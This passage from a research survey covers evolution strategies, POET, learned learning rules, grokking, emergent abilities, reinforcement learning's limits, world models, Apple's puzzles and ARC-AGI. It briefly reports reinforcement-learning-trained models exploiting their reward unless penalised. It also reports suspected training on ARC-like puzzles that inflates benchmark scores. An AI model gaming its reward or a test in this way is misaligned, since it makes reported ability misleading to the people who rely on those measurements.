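The comparison looks reasonably fair. Qiu and colleagues searched for good settings separately for each reinforcement learning run, but used the same settings for every evolution run. Each copy always gave its most probable answer, so differences in reward came from the weights rather than from random word choice. But Countdown is a single arithmetic puzzle, and all the models were small by current standards.

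They also tuned models to give shorter answers. Models trained with reinforcement learning tended to exploit the reward unless a penalty was added, while evolution strategies kept the models' behaviour reasonable. Their explanation is that evolution strategies improve a group of similar networks. A trick that works only with one exact setting of the weights earns little reward, because most of the mutated copies cannot perform it.

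It is still surprising that 30 random changes can give a useful direction among billions of weights. One plausible explanation is that ordinary training by gradient descent had already brought the models close to many good settings, so a fair share of random changes helped. If so, the result depends heavily on that training, and we can't expect the same efficiency from a network with random weights.

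In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues reduced the computation needed for mutations by building each large table of random changes from two thin ones. For a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, this can replace a million random numbers with 2,000. They reported results competitive with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks and trained a small language model from scratch without gradients. That model was far less capable than ordinary language models, but it shows that evolution strategies can at least begin to train one from random weights. In 2026, *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* used an evolution strategy to make a model's reports about its own knowledge more accurate.

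### Evolving the problems too

In all of this work, a person chose the task. Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley wanted the tasks to evolve as well, and in 2019 they published POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer. It trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. Each course has its own walker, and the program starts with one easy, flat course:

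1. Mutate some existing courses, for example by making a gap wider.
2. Discard new courses that are too easy or too hard for the present walkers. Prefer those that differ most from earlier courses.
3. Improve each walker on its own course with evolution strategies.
4. From time to time, try each walker on the other courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, it takes the resident's place.

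The transfers in step 4 matter because a walker can get stuck with a poor gait. In one run, the walker on flat ground moved forward on one knee, which worked well enough there. Its descendant on a course with stumps had to stand up to get over them. When that descendant returned to the flat course, it walked upright, moved faster than the original walker, and replaced it.

POET solved obstacle courses that evolution strategies could not solve by training on them directly. In direct training, a typical walker learned to stop in front of the first difficult obstacle, because falling over lowered its score. Wang and colleagues also trained walkers on a series of steadily harder courses that led straight to each target, and this failed on the hardest targets too. The result supports the view that useful stepping stones can lie off the direct route. But every course consisted of the same few kinds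 of obstacle, so POET could only produce better walkers and could not invent problems that required language or arithmetic.

### A world without rewards

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation without tasks or rewards, in which a neural network spreads only if the agents that carry it survive and reproduce. The agents live on a grid of up to 1,024 by 1,024 squares and need water, energy and biomass, the material of their bodies. An agent with enough of these can reproduce, and its offspring gets a copy of its network with a small random change to every weight. Agents die of hunger, thirst, attack or old age, and their biomass returns to the ground.

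Each network has between 10,000 and 25,000 weights and maps the agent's sensor readings to an action, such as moving, eating, attacking or reproducing. The networks start with random weights and have no memory. An agent's weights never change during its life, so all improvement comes from mutation and selection. Runs lasted up to two million steps, and the largest populations exceeded 60,000 agents.

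One experiment took place on a beach, with water on one side and dry land on the other. Agents that wandered inland usually failed to find their way back and died there. Over time, this moved most of the biomass from the water to the land, where the surviving agents could not get it. In a typical run without a compass sensor, the population starved and died out after about 185,000 steps. In a typical run with a compass, some agents began to travel inland, collect biomass and return to the water. Bejjani and colleagues call this mining, and they counted it whenever the loose biomass on land fell by at least 10% from its peak. They ran four trials in each condition:

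| Squares in the world | Starting population | Runs with mining, compass | Runs with mining, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

In these trials, mining without a compass appeared only in the largest world. That result comes from a single run, though, and on an island map such mining also appeared in three of four 512 × 512 runs. There is better evidence that large worlds make mining more reliable. In a further 192 runs on the beach, mining began at about six times the rate in 512 × 512 worlds as in 128 × 128 worlds, and populations died out at about one twenty-fifth the rate.

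Bejjani and colleagues compare their findings to some abilities that appear in language models only above a certain size. But in their experiments they enlarged the world and the population, not the networks. A larger population produces more mutants and is less likely to die out before a useful one appears. This could explain much of the effect without any new process at large scale.

In another experiment, some agents could see the 7 × 7 squares around them. In the largest ocean world, their populations averaged about 63,000, compared with 23,000 for blind agents. They moved less and ate more, which suggests they found food by sight. The advantage was smaller in a 128 × 128 world, where the averages were about 1,100 and 850. In the largest world, agents with vision also attacked less often but killed about three times as many victims per attack. This looks like hunting, but Bejjani and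 colleagues warn that blind agents sometimes crowd together, which changes how often a random attack hits someone. In the smaller worlds, blind agents could have high kill rates too.

Selection without any designed goal can turn random networks into competent foragers, but their behaviour still consists of reflexes. An agent cannot remember where it found food or learn from a mistake, so it does not develop during its lifetime.

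### Learning how to learn

If evolution's main achievement was a good learner, researchers could try to evolve a learning rule directly. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for one and published the result in *Nature* in 2025. Reinforcement learning normally uses a rule that people designed, which determines how an agent should change after it receives a reward. They replaced this rule with a second network, and trained it on the experience of many agents:

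1. Agents play games, choosing actions and making predictions. Nobody specifies what some of these predictions should be about.
2. The second network looks at what the agents did, what they predicted and what reward they got. It then sets targets for their actions and predictions.
3. The agents adjust their weights to get closer to the targets.
4. The program calculates how a small change to the second network would have affected the agents' later rewards, and changes it accordingly.

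Step 4 produces the agents' learning rule with gradients, not by mutation and selection of random variants. The process still resembles evolution because the rule slowly improves while many agents live and learn.

After learning from 57 Atari games, the rule outperformed the leading rules that people had designed for those games. Its average score over the middle half of the games was 13.86, on a scale where random play scores 0 and human performance scores 1. The rule also did very well on games that were not used to discover it, so its usefulness was not limited to Atari.

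This result weakens the idea that only evolution can produce a good learner. But researchers still chose the games and rewards and designed the agents' networks. Each agent also learned one game at a time, whereas a person can learn chess, cooking and a second language with the same brain and retain all three.

### Tidier networks?

Evolution might still produce networks with a better internal structure. Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley based their 2025 criticism of gradient descent on networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each network takes a point's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the point's colour. Visitors chose the pictures they liked, and NEAT mutated the networks behind them to produce the next set. Over many generations, simple patterns turned into recognisable pictures, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

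Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures. The outputs were almost identical, but the networks differed inside. In the evolved skull network, changing one weight could open or close the mouth, and changing another could make an eye wink. In the trained network, changing one weight usually distorted the picture in ways unrelated to its parts. Kumar and colleagues call the trained structure fractured, because the network handles one idea, such as the symmetry of a face, in several separate pieces, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect each other.

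The difference could matter for general intelligence. A network that learns a new fact about faces can apply it everywhere if it has a single representation of "face", but may miss some cases if it has several partial ones.

But the comparison does not show that mutation produces better structure than gradients, because several other things differed. People chose which pictures survived, without aiming at a skull from the start. The evolved networks started simple and grew gradually. Visitors may also have favoured pictures that changed in interesting ways, which would select for tidy networks. The gradient-trained networks only had to match the colours of a finished picture. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt Picbreeder with AI models in place of its visitors, notes that evolution fails to reproduce known Picbreeder images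 when it aims directly at them. The tidy structure probably comes more from the route people took than from mutation.

The networks were also tiny, and each drew only one picture. A language model learns from billions of examples, which may lead it to learn shared structure because it doesn't have room for a separate rule for every case. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same defect, but they showed it only in small ones.

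### How little evolution anyone has simulated

So far, no simulation that began with random networks has produced anything close to general intelligence. This would be strong evidence against artificial evolution if the experiments had been large, but they were minute compared with nature. A network in the ecological world has about 22,000 weights and needs roughly 44,000 operations to choose an action. For 63,000 agents over about two million steps, that comes to around 5 × 10^15 operations. By Cotra's estimate, the world's animals perform that many in half a billionth of a second. It is also about 20 billion times less than the 10^26 operations under which most of the 2026 Claude models fall. (The simulated world itself required further computation, but the same is true of the bodies and surroundings that Cotra left out.)

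The failure of small simulations is therefore weak evidence about what a large one could do, but their successes do not show that abilities would keep growing. Mining became more reliable as the world grew, but it did not lead to tools or planning. Similarly, POET's walkers ran out of new kinds of obstacle. A larger run might just produce more foragers and walkers unless the world also rewarded other abilities.

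Artificial evolution now produces its most useful results when combined with other methods. Evolution strategies improve language models already trained by gradient descent, and evolutionary search over computer programs uses language models to propose changes to the programs. When researchers can calculate a gradient, it usually gives a better direction for improving a model than mutation does, and takes less computation, so companies have little reason to begin training a large model with mutation alone.

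More computing power would not fix the design of the present simulations. An agent without memory cannot learn during its life, no matter how many generations came before it. Evolution could produce general intelligence in these simulations only if the networks could also acquire memory and change through experience, as animal brains do.

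## Do trained networks go beyond their training data?

A language model learns from a huge record of what people have already worked out, which evolution never had. When it solves a problem, it may be using a general ability or combining pieces of that record. The two are hard to separate. For example, someone who can add will get 4,817 + 2,936 right without having seen that sum before, but we could also describe this as recombining ten digits with a rule for carrying.

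Researchers can sometimes read a small network's weights to find out whether it stores its answers or calculates them. They can also compare a model before and after a stage of training to see whether it solves problems it could not have solved earlier in any reasonable number of attempts.

### Learning from the prompt

Suppose a user tells a language model that "flib 3" is 7, "flib 5" is 11 and "flib 8" is 17, then asks for "flib 10". A good model infers that flib means "double it and add one" and answers 21. This is called in-context learning, because the model learns the task from its input while its weights stay the same. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's GPT-3, learning this way, sometimes did as well as models trained on thousands of examples of the task.

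Several explanations of how this works imply different limits. On one account, the model uses the examples to identify which of its training tasks it has been given, so it would be recognising an old task rather than learning a new one. Other researchers showed that a transformer can carry out a learning method such as gradient descent while it processes its input, which would let it fit a rule that was not in its training data. The flib example doesn't show which account is right, because it combines a new word with a familiar rule.

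Copying from the prompt is also a common weakness, but training can reduce it. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, wrote prompts in which copying a nearby example gave one answer and following a rule that combined information from the whole prompt gave another. About a third of the 17 models tested preferred the copied answer, and a few were undecided. The rest preferred the answer that followed the rule, and were also more accurate. Further training on artificial documents that contained definitions of some endings, followed by questions about them, moved models towards the rule.

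### A network that worked out clock arithmetic

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes grokking, an effect that Power and colleagues noticed in small networks in 2022. The networks first memorised their training examples and did badly on all others. With thousands more passes through the same data, long after training seemed finished, they suddenly got the other examples right too.

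Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a small transformer that had grokked addition on a clock. The clock had 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gave 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network trained on only some of them. From its weights and internal activity, they worked out how it calculated the rest:

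1. Turn each number into an angle. The number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. With k = 1, the numbers sit on a circle like the hours on a clock face.
2. Combine the two angles by a rule from trigonometry: cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). A similar rule gives the sine.
3. Score each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is exactly 1 when c is right.
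4. Do this for several values of k and add up the scores.

The last step matters because, with a single value of k, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the closest wrong answer. With k = 1, the right answer, 37, scores 1 and the wrong answer 38 scores 0.998. With k = 30, 38 scores about −0.1, but a different wrong answer scores close to 1. Only 37 scores 1 for every value of k. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), networks of this kind used between three and eight values of k.

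Nanda and colleagues also found that the change was less sudden than it looked. The network first memorised answers, then gradually built the general method alongside them, and finally removed the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorised answers acted as noise that hid the general method, so the parts responsible for the jump in the test score existed before the score rose.

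This is strong evidence against the view that gradient descent can only store and blend examples. The training data contained no trigonometry, and the method gives the right answer for pairs that were not in the data. But all 113 numbers did appear in training, and the method would be wrong on a clock with 114 hours, so the network generalized only within its task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* reports that different training settings produced different circuits for the same sums. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability* reports that grokking also occurs when large language models learn from text, and that it happens at different times for different abilities.

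### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Jason Wei and colleagues made a related claim about model size in 2022. They called an ability emergent if large models have it, small ones lack it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones, as *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) reports. Scores on such abilities stay close to chance up to some size and then rise sharply. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian among Wei and colleagues' examples.

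Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the method of scoring may create the jump. Suppose a model must write a long number, and a marker gives credit only if every digit is right. If each digit is right with probability p, independently of the others, the model gets a 20-digit number right with probability p^20:

| Each digit right | 5-digit answer right | 20-digit answer right |
|---|---|---|
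| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

The first column shows steady progress throughout, but the last column barely changes while the model improves from 50% to 70%, and then it jumps. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) confirmed this pattern in experiments and found that the jump is sharper for longer sequences.

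The explanation works for many reported cases, but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at many points during training and scored them by the probability they gave to the correct option, which can rise smoothly. The scores still stayed flat until the training loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained the same kind of model repeatedly from different random starts. When the models added numbers longer than those in training, their results fell into two clusters, even with a continuous score. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also objects to how Schaeffer and colleagues decided what counts as a jump. Four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have fallen below their threshold for a jump.

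The two sides are easier to reconcile now than in 2023. A model may learn many small skills, each rather abruptly, while the average loss across thousands of them falls smoothly, as the scaling laws predict. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) supports this by showing that changing the activity of a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use, made an ability appear earlier than it otherwise would have. So although some jumps come from how tests are scored, others reflect a real change inside the network.

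However, a sudden jump in ability is poor evidence on whether training produces new abilities, because an ability that appears suddenly can still be a recombination of familiar material, and a new one can develop slowly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposedly emergent abilities to a mixture of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language.

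### Does reinforcement learning add anything?

Silver and Sutton hope that reinforcement learning will take networks beyond human data. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems or just makes it succeed more often on problems it could already sometimes solve.

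They used a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 1%, a single attempt nearly always fails. But the chance of at least one success is about 15% with 16 attempts, 47% with 64 and 92% with 256. (In practice nobody knows p. Researchers therefore draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random k of the n would include one.)

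Allowing more attempts can reverse the ranking of two models. In a hypothetical test of 100 problems, the base model, which has had no reinforcement learning, has a 1% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems and no chance on the other 20. The trained model always solves 60 problems and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 60 and the base model usually solves at most one. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves about 74, while the trained model still solves 60.

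Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models of up to 32 billion weights, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics benchmark, the largest base model was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version after 128 attempts. Over one training run, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could solve.

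A model given many attempts can guess a correct answer, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hard questions it had answered correctly, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. This suggests that the base models were mostly not guessing. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reached a similar result with a small model. The test used 29 problems that the model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

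One cause may be the training method itself. The usual method compares a group of attempts at the same problem and reinforces those with rewards above the group's average. If every attempt fails, every reward and the average are 0, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a model therefore learns least from the problems it most needs to learn from. For such problems, they gave models a small number of worked solutions from a stronger teacher, then applied reinforcement learning. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, partly because of the teacher's solutions, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

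Yue and colleagues likewise found that a small model solved more problems, however many attempts it was allowed, after learning from a stronger model's solutions. They concluded that new reasoning patterns can come from a teacher but not from current reinforcement learning. But the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, so to judge this conclusion we would need to know where it got those patterns.

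Treating pass@k as the limit of what a model can do has another problem. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible text, including any proof short enough to write down, so with unlimited attempts it could solve any problem whose solution can be written down. Yue and colleagues accept this but reply that their base models needed only 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a fair reply for their benchmarks. Even so, a student who gets a proof right once in 256 tries, and cannot tell which try was right, has not mastered the subject. If general intelligence means reliable performance, raising the success rate from 1% to 60% is a large part of achieving it.

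### Longer training and new combinations

Critics of Yue and colleagues argue that most of the training runs were too short. Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model for much longer in a project called ProRL. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the range of problems the model could solve kept growing on some difficult programming tasks and some unfamiliar ones, but plateaued on others.

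Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, suggest why the length of training matters. Suppose that at one point in a solution a model takes a decent step 60% of the time, a poor one 39.9% of the time and the best one 0.1% of the time. A thousand attempts include the best step about once, so early training mostly moves probability from the poor step to the decent one. The model scores higher but becomes less varied. Once it takes the decent step almost every time, that step earns only the average reward, so training stops raising its probability. A rare success with the best step now earns more than average, and the probability of that step starts to rise. On this account, Yue and colleagues' results come from the first stage and ProRL's from the second. The second stage can happen only if the model still sometimes takes the best step after the first,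 which may not always be the case.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reinforcement learning can build new skills out of old ones. They first taught a model single operations on strings of letters. If one operation reverses a string and another doubles it, applying them in that order turns "abc" into "cbacba". After reinforcement learning on some combinations, the model could carry out combinations it had not seen, including longer chains than any in that training. The skill also carried over to the number puzzle Countdown, as long as the model already knew the puzzle's basic operations. Training on the same data by next-token prediction had none of these effects.

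This is evidence for new abilities, but the conditions seem to matter a good deal. In a similar experiment with chains of algebra problems, *Select and Improve* (2026) found that a model learned to solve chains of three to five parts through reinforcement learning only if it had first been shown worked examples with two parts. Without those examples it made no progress, even though it could already perform each skill separately. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills and found that the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that combined them. On problems that needed a different strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems, and its smallest model reached 69% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

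In all these studies, the combinations may have appeared in the base model's training text. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) ruled this out in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by training a small transformer from scratch on data they had generated. It learned rules for shortening strings, such as "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a", which together turn "bae" into "bc" and then "a". During reinforcement learning, the network received a long string and earned a reward if its output ended with the right letter. It could write at most 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time.

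The researchers sorted 80 such problems into five groups of 16 by difficulty. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base network solved ten in the easiest group, three in the next, one in the third and none in the two hardest. After reinforcement learning, the network could solve problems from the hardest groups within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several rules in a single step, such as turning "bae" straight into "a", although its original training data contained no such shortcuts. The shortcuts became common only after thousands of rounds of training, and the network then used the same ones repeatedly.

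Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, on simplifying logic circuits. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved problems beyond the length limit, even in 1,024 attempts. Afterward it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 in four groups of increasing difficulty, with 16 attempts each. In seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that its training had never required.

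The length limit makes it unclear how much this proves. With more space, the base network might have solved some of the same problems slowly, so the training may have taught it to be brief. But the network put the shortcuts together itself and they were valid, and mathematicians also make progress by turning a long derivation into a single step. Reinforcement learning never reliably produced the shortcuts when the base network's training data lacked runs of several shortenings in a row.

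Evidence about models that use tools is thinner. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a model a search tool and questions that required one search to inform the next, such as the nationality of a film's director. Reinforcement learning made five of 100 questions newly solvable within 64 attempts and made one no longer solvable. They call this a genuine expansion. However, if training made no difference and each of those six changes was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Their comparison with imitation is more convincing. On the same questions, the reinforcement learning model solved nine that a model trained on expert demonstrations could not, while the imitation model solved one that the reinforcement learning model could not.

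These experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can produce abilities that a base model did not have in any practical sense, mostly by combining parts it already had. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar consensus that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable where it already succeeds and may add something new near the edge of its competence. If each gain moves that edge outward, a long series of gains could extend a model's abilities very far, which may partly explain how AI systems came to prove open conjectures in 2026. Public experiments have not shown how far such a series can continue, since nearly all of them used small models and short training.

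### Boards and orbits

A network might also go beyond its data by forming a model of the process that produced the data. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) by training a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. They didn't give it the board or the rules. They then trained probes, small separate networks that predict some fact from a larger network's internal activity. The probes predicted with high accuracy whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty.

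Because a probe might find information that the network does not use, Li and colleagues changed the network's internal activity to match a different board. Its predictions changed to suit the new position. A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that the network encoded each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of by colour, which lets the same rules work for both players. A probe that took only a weighted sum could read the board from this encoding. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the work with seven families of language models and found further support for the hypothesis.

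Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a very different result in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on the paths of planets, and it learned to predict them very accurately. Under Newton's law, the gravitational force is proportional to the product of the two masses and falls with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. To test whether the network had learned anything like this law, they gave it a little data on forces and had it predict the rest. The forces it predicted followed a nonsensical law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure persisted with 20 billion tokens of training data.

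The difference probably comes from what each task requires. In Othello, whether a move is legal depends on the whole board, and it is hard to see how a network could predict moves well without keeping track of it. An orbit is a smooth, repeating curve, which can be continued without knowing what causes it. Kepler, too, described the planets' paths accurately in the early 1600s without knowing the law of gravity. Newton, who found the law decades later, also knew about falling objects and the tides, while the network was trained only on orbits.

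So the orbit study shows that a network can make accurate predictions without having found the underlying law, though not that networks cannot find such laws. This weakens the argument that anything which answers questions about the world correctly must have a model of it. The difference also matters in practice, because Vafa and colleagues found that models whose guesses fitted the true law or rules more closely did better at learning new tasks that depended on them.

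### Apple's puzzles

A network that has learned a general procedure should be able to apply it to larger problems than those it learned from, which the recurrent networks in the SCAN experiment could not do. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple tested whether reasoning models can, using puzzles whose size they could increase one step at a time. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 32,767 for fifteen.

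The models had to list every move, and beyond a certain puzzle size their accuracy collapsed to zero. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and none with nine disks. It failed much sooner on River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents share a boat and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is present. It already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves. The Apple team took the collapse as a sign that the models' reasoning has a fundamental limit.

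The most common objection is that the Tower of Hanoi tests whether a model can make a long series of moves without a mistake. The fifteen-disk puzzle takes tens of thousands of moves, so a model that makes each one correctly 99.99% of the time would finish in only about 4% of attempts. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked several models for a short computer program that prints the solution for fifteen disks, and reported very high accuracy. It concluded that the models understood the puzzle but could not write out all the moves. But this test was preliminary, and the program is a standard exercise in programming courses, so the models may have remembered it from their training data.

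The Apple team replied that the collapse remained when they removed the randomness from the model's choice of words, and that it also occurred in short puzzles. The second point is the better one, because a model without randomness can still make mistakes. Eleven moves are too few for rare slips to add up. (River Crossing has no solution at all for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three, so failures on those would prove nothing, but that does not excuse a failure with three pairs.)

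A model can manage more than 100 moves of the Tower of Hanoi yet fail at a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* argues that the number of moves is a bad measure of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi a simple rule determines each move, whereas River Crossing requires the player to search among options and avoid dead ends. Training data could also explain the result, since the Tower of Hanoi is far more common in textbooks than this version of River Crossing. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. A fairer test would use a newly invented puzzle with a simple rule and a long solution, because a model that relied on memory would fail it.

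Work on these puzzles in 2026 investigates where the errors come from. *LEAD* (2026) puts the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt and requires the model to give each move and the resulting position without using tools. Because the model doesn't have to discover a plan, a failure must come from choosing the wrong move or recording the disks' positions incorrectly. In one version of the test, the model sees only the current position and makes a single move, so its earlier text cannot affect its choice. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports limits on models' performance as puzzles of this type get larger.

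Researchers seem to have published few scores on Apple's puzzles for the strongest models of late 2026, so the puzzle sizes at which models' accuracy collapsed in 2025 are a poor guide to what the newer models can do. In its best run on ARC-AGI-3, which was near-perfect, GPT-6 Astra had to work out the rules of unfamiliar games and plan its moves, a task closer to River Crossing than to the Tower of Hanoi. That result makes it unlikely that Astra is generally unable to plan in new puzzles, but it doesn't show whether Astra could list 32,767 Tower of Hanoi moves without a mistake.

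## Can they learn an unfamiliar task quickly and keep learning?

François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill, gave a formula for it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), when he was an AI researcher at Google. If we leave out the weights he gives to different tasks and courses of training, the formula is roughly:

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

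- Skill is the level of performance that the system reaches on a task.
- Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the solution that the system could not have got from its practice examples, so it is close to 0 if the test merely repeats them.
- Priors are the part of the solution that the system had before it started, whether from evolution or from its designers.
- Experience is the useful information that the system received while learning.

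Suppose two systems reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. One had priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.6/0.3 = 2. The other had priors of 0.5 and experience of 0.7, so it scores 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. They perform equally well, but the first is four times as intelligent on this task.

Chollet measures these quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which nobody can calculate in general. Legg and Hutter's formula has the same problem. Chollet therefore also made a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI), in which he tried to keep priors and experience small and generalisation difficulty high.

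### Three generations of puzzles

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the three versions of the test so far. All three avoid language and rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can move or collide.

Each ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one task, the rule is to colour yellow every area that a green outline completely encloses. People take about 30 seconds per task.

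ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but needs several steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds. A task might include a key that gives one colour to shapes with one hole and another colour to shapes with two. The solver must recognise it as a key, count the holes in the other shapes and recolour them.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of games with no instructions on what the keys do or how to win. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 squares in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a square. In the public game ls20, for example, the player steers a block through a maze and has to discover that certain squares change a pattern and that the exit opens only when the pattern is right. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

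The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a is the player's number of actions on a level and h is the human baseline, then

level score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Only actions in the game count, and the player may think for as long as it likes between them. Squaring makes trial and error lower the score more, so a system that needs ten times as many actions as the human gets 1% for the level instead of 10%. Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5.

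Suppose the human baseline is 20 actions on every level, and an AI system completes the first four levels in 20, 25, 40 and 50 actions but fails the fifth. Its level scores are 1, 0.64, 0.25, 0.16 and 0. The weighted sum is 1 + 1.28 + 0.75 + 0.64 = 3.67, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives 24% for the game. Another rule limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/15, so a system cannot make up for a missing level by being very efficient on the others.

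The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games because it included only games that at least two of ten members of the public completed. It sets the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who finished it (the third-lowest if four people finished). The average person would not necessarily score 100%, and someone who often got stuck would score well below that.

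### From under 1% to 100%

ARC-AGI-1 remained a hard test for years. The best entry in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a network adjusts its weights using a puzzle's few examples before answering.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose faster. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24% with a network of 4 billion weights. At the end of that year, ARC Prize reported scores of 37.6% for the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% for a system that had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly refine its answers. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with 91.25% and that three other teams passed 85%. The contest entries ran offline on limited hardware, so they could not use the largest commercial models.

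The foundation does not regard all of this progress as better learning. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the correct ones, which makes new puzzles less novel to the model. The foundation suspects that something like this has happened, intentionally or not. Its test prompt for Gemini 3 gave the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colours, but the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, matching the colour code that ARC-AGI uses. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concluded that leading models could still reason only in areas their knowledge covered.

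ARC-AGI-3 was partly a response to this problem. Its hidden games are harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately different from them. These are the main results on the hidden set that the foundation uses for commercial models:

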